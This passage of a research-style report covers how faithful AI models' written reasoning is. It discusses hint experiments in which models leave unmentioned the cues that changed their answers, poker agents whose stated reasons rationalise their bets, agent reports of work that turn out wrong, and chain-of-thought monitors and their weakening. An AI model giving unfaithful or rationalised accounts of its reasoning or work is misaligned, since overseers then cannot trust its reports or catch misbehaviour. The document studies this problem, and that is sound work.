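Turpin and others made this kind of test well known in 2023. They added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the cues shifted the models' answers but the written reasoning didn't mention them. Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked them to. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, but the problem remains. In 2025, Yanda Chen and others found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1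 did so in 39%.

Young ran a larger version of this test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning in each of these cases depended on the hint. By this measure, the share that did ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the difference.

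Young also scored the same cases another way. A program first searched the reasoning for telltale words, such as "professor", and counted any match as a mention. Three other language models then voted on the remaining cases.

| Hint | Changed answers | Credited, by Claude's judgement | Credited, by word search and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
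| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data on the question includes it | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor's opinion is one of the least credited hints in one column and the most credited in the other. Reasoning that mentions the professor but then argues for the answer on other grounds would pass the word search but could fail Claude's stricter test. A single published rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was defined. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its earlier figure, probably in part because the new hints were more explicit.

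Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a test on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Studies that use only misleading hints may therefore make a model's stated reasoning look more complete than it is.

Someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint. A word search found mentions of it in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt only told the model to select an answer, so a short reply did not need to explain where the answer came from.

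*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A professor's opinion might lead the model to find an argument for answer B that it would otherwise have missed. If that argument then produces the answer, the reasoning is accurate but incomplete. The test can also err in the other direction, because a model can mention a hint that had no effect. So although the test is good evidence that reasoning omits influences, it does little to show that the rest of the reasoning is false.

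### Poker players who explain their bets

Most of these experiments involve a single answer. In *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents made a long series of decisions while playing Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which each player has two cards that opponents cannot see. There are up to four rounds of betting, one before any shared cards are on the table and one each when there are three, four and five. At each turn a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise it.

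Six models from 2025, including GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, played alongside five simple programs with fixed styles. One program bet aggressively with almost any cards, for example, and another rarely entered a hand. The experiment had 50 matches of 30 hands each.

Wang and colleagues recorded three things:

- **What the agent says.** Before the game carried out each action, the agent wrote a short reason and filled in a form with the action and the considerations behind it.
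- **What it believes about its opponents.** After each hand, the agent updated a profile of every opponent, with scores from 0 to 1 for five traits, such as aggressiveness and risk tolerance. The program put these profiles into the prompt for the next decision.
- **What an outside auditor finds.** A language model compared the reason with the action, the profiles and facts about the game, such as the estimated chance of winning. A rule-based program made a simpler check.

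An explanation counted as rationalised if it contradicted the action or the facts, gave an implausible justification, or left out relevant beliefs. The table covers 2,427 decisions.

| Shared cards on the table | Decisions | Rationalised, by the language model | Rationalised, by the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| Three | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| Four | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| Five | 192 | 65% | 39% |

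By the language model's count, the rate of mismatch between what agents said and what they did roughly doubled when shared cards appeared, then stayed about the same. Across all stages, it ranged from 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 55% for GPT-4.1-mini. It was 77% for high-risk actions and 38% for the rest. Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as decisions become more complex, but the auditing also became less reliable in the later stages, so part of the rise may come from the auditor. The rules flagged all 278 high-risk actions, so they don't provide an independent check on them.

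The paper also uses "faithful" in a weaker sense than usual. A stated reason counts as faithful if it is consistent with the record, whether or not it produced the action. An agent that folds and writes "my cards are weak" passes if its cards are weak, even if it would have folded any hand at that point.

The agents' beliefs matched some facts better than others. All the models soon agreed on which of the five programs were the most aggressive, a trait that shows directly in how a player bets. They disagreed about which tolerated risk, although they had seen similar behaviour. The evidence that the profiles match real behaviour is weaker than it looks, because each correlation rests on only five opponents and the paper reports the best match from several measures of behaviour.

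Wang and colleagues then tested whether the beliefs affect the bets. They changed one score in a profile, for example from 0.50 to 0.92, left the rest of the prompt alone and reran the decision. Editing the aggressiveness score changed 25.3% of actions, averaged over the six models and both directions, but rerunning the same decisions without any edit changed 24.6%.

The paper argues that the edits still had an effect, because about 89% of the changes were in the expected direction, while random changes have no direction. This is hard to reconcile with its own finding that, in five of the six models, the share of folds moved the same way whether the aggressiveness score went up or down. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that these agents act on what their profiles contain. An agent that writes "I raised because this opponent is timid" may have a matching belief in its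 profile but not have used it.

### Do simulated people give human reasons?

A twin's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, and it may not be the reason the real person would give. The Columbia study and the interview study compared only answers, so they do not show how often Ruth and her twin would give similar reasons. Even when a simulation's reasons sound human, they can refer to different things than people's reasons do. In the foreign-policy experiments, simulated and human groups reacted to different parts of the same text.

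Suppose Ruth and her twin both favour gun permits and both cite her brother's accident. Their agreement would not show that their opinions have the same cause, partly because people are often wrong about their own reasons. Wang and colleagues cite the classic 1977 paper on this by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of its experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice. A simulated shopper would probably also talk about quality, because people explain purchases that way in the text that models learn from, so its explanation would match the real shoppers' even though both could be wrong.

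Researchers can learn more by making the same change for people and agents. If they move the stockings around and both groups keep choosing the pair on the right, position affects both. This is better evidence of a shared process than a matching explanation, but it isn't proof, since a person may be examining the pairs from left to right while a model has learned to favour the last item in a list.

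The method works only for things that researchers can change for both the person and the twin. They can vary the wording of a question, the order of the options or the argument a participant reads first, so comparing treatment effects is also the best available way to test whether the two sets of answers have the same causes. Personal histories, which make a twin different from a generic respondent, are the hardest part to test, because researchers can delete the hunting accident from the twin's prompt but not from Ruth's life.

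### Replaying a run with one thing changed

Researchers can change an agent's whole past, which they can't do with a person. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Liu and others in which agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. When the researchers replaced most of the record of 80 earlier rounds with invented rounds of cooperation, one model's rate of cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. The record of past rounds clearly had a large effect on that agent's choices, whatever reasons it gave for refusing to cooperate.

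The same approach can test a single step of a long task. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), agents do office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying refunds and cancelling orders. The researchers collected 62 failed runs, with 66 steps on average. A second model reads a failed run, picks a step and proposes one replacement action. The program restores the shop to its state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times, then replays the agent's original action from the same point five times for comparison:

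$$\text{causal repair}=P(\text{success}\mid\text{new action})-P(\text{success}\mid\text{original action})$$

Without the second term, successes that happened by chance would be attributed to the diagnosis. When the program picked a step at random and replayed the agent's original action, 27.7% of the runs succeeded anyway.

In one run, a customer was owed compensation for late deliveries. The agent paid the refunds but sent an unacceptable email at step 43. Most of the diagnosing models proposed a better email at that step. With GPT-6 Astra's email, the agent succeeded in all 5 continuations, compared with 1 of 5 with the original, so the repair scored 80 points. Claude Fable 5.1 instead had the agent look up an order at step 34. That worked in 3 of 5 continuations, compared with none for the original action, and scored 60 points.

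Both changes appear to repair the run, but neither shows why the agent wrote the bad email. Canale and Soulis say that an effective repair may not correspond to the original cause. With only five continuations, chance could easily produce a gap of 3 to 0.

Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 diagnosing models, with an average of 51.3 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.9, and Claude Fable 5.1, which ran below its highest reasoning setting, scored 36.1. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Agreement with other models predicted success poorly. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model but ranked eighth for repairs.

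*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests a step by having the same model choose again at that step many times, without proposing a better action, and checking whether the failure becomes rarer. For example, a support agent might look up an order, decide on a refund it should not give, and then pay it. Choosing again at the harmless lookup also makes the failure rarer, because the agent then gets another chance at the refund decision. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference, since the outcome is more or less fixed after that.

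Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose a run fails only if steps 1 and 2 both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent chooses again. With both mistakes kept, the run always fails, and with both steps chosen again it fails 9% of the time ($0.3^2$), so together the two steps account for a difference of 0.91. If the researchers change one step and keep the other mistake, failures drop from 100% to 30%. Each step then seems to account for 0.70, which adds up to 1.40. Shah divides the credit with the averaging rule behind SHAP:

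$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0.3)+(0.3-0.09)\bigr]=0.455$$

The two shares now add up to 0.91. On an artificial case of this kind, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45. It has passed such tests only on artificial cases with known answers, so these tests don't show how well it would do on real agents' runs.

Using replay to test each step of a 66-step run with 20 continuations takes 1,320 continuations, or about as much computing as 660 complete runs. Testing every combination of steps is impossible, so Shah's program samples combinations. The tools also have to be simulated, because replaying a step with real tools would repeat its effects, such as paying a customer the same refund 20 times.

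Researchers have found cheaper versions, each of which gives something up:

- *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps all earlier steps fixed, edits the text the model receives at one decision and compares only the decisions that follow from it. This avoids confusion from unrelated later events, but doesn't show whether the run would have ended differently.
- *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of an assistant's replies in a finished conversation and replays the user's later messages as recorded. A real user might have responded differently to the new reply.
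- *CausalFlow* (2026) runs the later steps again where a program can execute them, and otherwise has a model predict the result. In the second case it no longer tests the cause.

### Inside the model

Replay shows that an input or a step made a difference, but not how the model used it. With an open-weight model, researchers can also record its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text, and train a simple classifier to find information in them. Young cites studies suggesting that a model's activations may indicate whether its answer is correct even when the written reasoning does not. Such a classifier can find information that no log contains, but it shows only that the information is present, not that the model used it.

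To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations, for example by activation patching. Ruth's twin changes its answer on gun permits when a city replaces her rural county. Researchers could copy a small part of the activations from the city run into the county run. If the answer flips, that part probably carries the county's influence. However, Wang and colleagues cite later studies showing that the method's results depend on details of the experiment and are sometimes artefacts.

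Researchers have also applied this approach to personas. *The Assistant Axis*, the study that tracked how the default assistant character drifts in conversation, measured the drift along a direction in the activations that separates the assistant from other characters a model can play. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made models more likely to present themselves as someone or something else, which is evidence that the direction helps produce the character. Such a measure can reveal how far a model has drifted from its usual character without anyone interviewing the agent, but it doesn't measure how closely the model matches Ruth.

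Chaduvula and colleagues point out that these methods explain behaviour at a single inference step, so they have the same limitation as SHAP. Patching might correctly show that a date in the prompt led the model to book the wrong flight, but not that the date came from a bad search much earlier. To explain the whole run, researchers would have to connect tests inside the model with the log and replays of the earlier steps. Outside researchers can't do this for the leading commercial models because their activations are not public.

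### How far to rely on written reasoning

Written reasoning is more practical to use than replay or activations because it is already there for every run and anyone can read it. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that, in practical settings, an automated monitor detects misbehaviour better when it reads the reasoning than when it sees only the actions. Longer reasoning was usually more informative. Baker and others, whom Young cites, argue that reasoning can be useful without being a complete account of the computation. For example, a developer who wants to catch an agent that skips an eligibility check only needs the reasoning to contain some sign of the skip.

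There is also evidence that models depend more on their written reasoning when a task is hard. In a 2026 forum post, Dhoot reports that eleven models readily followed simple hints, but that when a hint required real computation, the computation appeared in the written reasoning. Most hint experiments use hints that a model can follow in one step, so this result suggests that they test the cases where written reasoning is least informative.

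This is somewhat reassuring for developers worried about complicated misbehaviour, but not for those worried about bias. Preferring a partner airline or the first flight on a list requires no computation, and neither does stereotyping rural women. Written reasoning is most likely to omit these influences, and they matter most when agents simulate people.

Even supporters of relying on written reasoning have never treated it as a guarantee. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls it promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. In March 2026, OpenAI reported the reassuring result that models had surprisingly little control over the content of their reasoning.

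Later findings are less reassuring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

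Training may be able to reverse some of this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The reward requires no human labels. They tried this training on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less informative, and the reasoning improved in all three. The training also made reasoning more relevant to the final answer in models that had not been altered this way. A better link between reasoning and answer would make written reasoning more useful, but would not ensure that it mentions the partner airline.

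## What users and the people simulated are told

When an agent books the wrong flight, the customer has to rely on what the company shows her to find out why, which may be a log, a summary of the model's reasoning or a one-line explanation. She can't rerun the task repeatedly to find the cause herself. People whose interviews are used to build digital twins depend even more on what they are told, because they may never see the twins' answers.

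### Do displayed reasons help users catch mistakes?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this with difficult science and mathematics problems from India's engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people saw different explanations.

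| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more correct answers than people who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that written reasoning makes people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. People who saw arguments for and against did best on wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 of these, so a gap of 7 points could easily be due to chance.

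The last column is more worrying because participants preferred the one-sided argument when they rated whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. That argument could not be a record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer, because a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote it afterwards.

Ehsan and others (2026), whom Vineis and colleagues cite, warn that showing users a model's written reasoning can create an illusion of explainability, in which they feel they understand the system because they have read something that looks like its thinking. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, the description of a workshop on this subject, lists other things that users of an agent need to understand, such as the chain of actions it could set off and the risks involved. Altering a model's reasoning sometimes changes its answer, so *Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a paper from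 the workshop, goes too far in arguing that written reasoning is never causally tied to what produced the output. The warning about an illusion still holds, because readers can mistake partly faithful reasoning for a complete account.

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 559 people solved ten problems in the style of the American law-school admission test with a model's help. Seeing a summary of the model's reasoning raised their trust but not their scores, and seeing the full reasoning of an open-weight model lowered their scores. People in every group greatly overestimated how well they had done. Fernandes and colleagues suggest having users reason for themselves first.

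### Logs, checklists and previews

An agent's log is harder to check than a single answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used the agent to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed the log when it listed three items added to a food order, although the browser showed two.

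The researchers then designed a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. In the third study, participants judged finished runs using this display and using the ordinary log. The effect size in the table, Hedges' $g$, is the difference between the means, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for small samples.

| | Ordinary log | New display | $g$ | 95% interval |
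|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Seconds taken when they caught an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when they missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The rise in misplaced confidence is larger, though its interval only just excludes zero. A plausible cause is that the researchers wrote the checklist from the agent's own reasoning, so the display showed a green tick when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. A checklist built from tool results might do better.

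Questionnaires can make a display look more useful than it is, because ratings of trust rise easily. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model's explanations of charts about another AI system raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.47 standard deviations and of their trust by 0.39, but these ratings do not show that people understood the system better. *Task-State Governance* (2026) reports a measure closer to behaviour as well as trust ratings. Its 37 participants supervised an agent either through chat or through a console that shows the state of the task. The console raised trust from 4.36 to 5.54, and 11 people used it to reset the task to an earlier state, compared with two who did so through chat.

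Many users don't read the details. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the displayed reasoning or gave up reading it because there was too much. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb. In a preliminary study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 12 users could describe paying less attention to an agent but did not necessarily notice it at the time.

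A short preview before an agent acts may therefore help more than a long log. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), nearly all the students were dissatisfied when an agent sent an email without showing it to them first, although some wanted no interruptions while it searched their files. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends showing screenshots or short replays as evidence, because an agent's own report of its work can be wrong. Before booking, the flight agent could show the customer the date and fare from the airline's database rather than the model's description of them.

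### What developers publish about their agents

Users also need to know how a company has tested its agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles what developers had made public about 30 widely used agents by 31 December 2025. The agents include chat products, browser agents and platforms that businesses use to build their own agents.

| Public information | Agents out of 30 |
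|---|---|
| No results of internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about outside testing | 23 |
| No documented default of telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| Detailed log of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without a detailed log | 6 |
| Results on tests of capability | 9 |
| No documented way to stop the agent | 4 |

Only four products had safety documents about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Most other developers published nothing on safety or relied on documents about the underlying model. Tests of the model alone can miss risks that an agent's tools, memory and permissions create. According to the AI Agent Index website, of the 13 most autonomous agents, only these four disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself.

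The Index measures disclosure, not safety. A company may test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing, and Staufer and colleagues ran no tests of their own. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Some entries will also have changed in the past year.

Responsibility is hard to assign when several companies build one agent. An airline might configure its booking agent on one company's platform, using another company's model. The airline can't inspect the model, and the platform's owner can't foresee every use. Staufer and colleagues found that such platforms generally leave it to the business customer to tell people they are talking to an AI. Six of the 30 agents also present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, which makes them hard to recognise.

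### Consent to a digital twin

People who agree to have a digital twin can't skip individual questions as they could in a survey, because the twin will answer for them questions that nobody has written yet. The consent form therefore has to cover who may question the twin, about what and for how long.

The twin can also reveal things Ruth never said. In the interviews that Park and colleagues labelled, participants implied but did not state an answer to roughly three in ten survey questions. Removing Ruth's name doesn't solve this, because a two-hour life story may still identify her.

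A wrong answer from Ruth's twin can harm her too. Stanford HAI lists reputational damage, loss of privacy and overreliance on the results among the risks of such simulations, and calls for monitoring and consent mechanisms. Twins match individuals weakly on many subjects, and someone who doesn't know Ruth can't tell which answers are wrong. Brunet (2026) argues in *Identity from the Outside* that how closely a copy resembles a person depends partly on who is judging, since a spouse knows things that a stranger doesn't. An employer or insurer who questioned Ruth's twin would usually be in the stranger's position.

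How easily a participant can withdraw depends on how the researchers built the twin. If it is a transcript placed in a prompt, they can remove the twin by deleting the transcript, though any answers it has already given will remain. If they fine-tuned a model on the participant's answers together with a thousand other people's, the participant's influence is spread through the weights, and removing it reliably could mean retraining the model without that person's answers. Participants should know which kind of twin the researchers will build before agreeing to take part.

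Brunet describes a more limited copy, called a delegate, which has one task and a fixed lifespan. A delegate of Ruth might answer questions for one health study and then be deleted. These limits would prevent most reuse, but they would also rule out the long-running panels that make twins attractive to companies.

Someone can also build a twin from public posts, biographies or published interviews without contacting the person. The person has no chance to refuse, correct mistakes or ask for deletion, and may never learn that the twin exists. The twin may also be less accurate than one based on an interview conducted for the purpose, since Facebook posts did not reliably help models predict personality. The case for allowing some of these twins is strongest for public figures, whose recorded views are already open to study.

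The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data even when they are public. Organisations must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and the regulation restricts reuse that is incompatible with those purposes. Scientific research has more freedom to reuse data, but a company that wants to sell digital twins made from research interviews can't assume that the original consent covers the sale. Where consent is the legal basis, "it shall be as easy to withdraw as to give consent", though withdrawal does not make earlier uses unlawful.

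### What buyers and readers of simulated surveys need to know

Companies such as Simile and Aaru sell simulated people's answers to businesses. Simile's founders can cite an unusually detailed validation, the interview study of 1,052 Americans. That study is evidence only about the interviews and questions it used, so a client who wants to know whether people will buy a new yoghurt needs a separate test.

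A buyer should be wary of a single figure such as "90% accuracy", because predicting the average answer for everyone can score as well as simulating each person. The seller should therefore report how a simple baseline scored on the same questions, and whether the human answers could have been in the model's training data.

Professional codes already require researchers to disclose much of what readers need to know about ordinary surveys. The American Association for Public Opinion Research expects its members to disclose who paid for a survey, how they worded the questions and how they recruited the sample. The International Chamber of Commerce and ESOMAR, an industry association, revised their international market-research code in 2025 with AI and synthetic data in mind.

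For a simulated survey, the equivalent information would include the model and its version, the prompt, the source of the personas and the number of real people whose answers the researchers used as a check. The number of real people matters most, because a sample size of 10,000 normally implies a small margin of error, but 10,000 simulated answers can all share the same bias. A newspaper that printed only the number of simulated answers would mislead its readers, even if it mentioned that the respondents were simulated.

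### The law on disclosure and explanation

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Act set this duty to start on 2 August 2026, seven months after the AI Agent Index stopped collecting data. The duty fits the flight agent and an automated interviewer like Ruth's. The Article does not require anyone to tell Ruth that she has a twin, because she never talks to the twin.

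Article 86 of the Act separately gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in certain decisions that significantly affect them. The right covers most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, but not an ordinary flight change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for these high-risk uses until as late as December 2027, but not the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

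The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some fully automated decisions. In a credit-scoring case in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. A plausible reason that a model writes afterwards would not meet that standard unless the company could show that it matched the process, which could be hard if the agent is built on another company's model.

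### The case for disclosure and its costs

Without disclosure, users can't judge how closely to supervise an agent, and people who are simulated can't refuse uses they object to. Staufer and colleagues think their results suggest that voluntary reporting is not enough and governments may need to require reporting. A short standard form would take developers little work if they have already done the tests. But detailed accounts of an agent's safeguards could help attackers, so some results may have to go to independent testers instead of the public.

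More information can also make users worse off, as the full reasoning did in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues. That risk is a reason to choose carefully what appears on the screen, but it doesn't justify withholding the log from someone investigating a mistake.

Openness about the methods behind digital twins can conflict with the privacy of the people simulated. Park and colleagues kept their interviews private, which protects the participants but prevents outsiders from repeating the study in full. A company could let an independent auditor question its twins without seeing the transcripts, but it would have to limit the questions, because enough answers could reveal what the transcripts contain.
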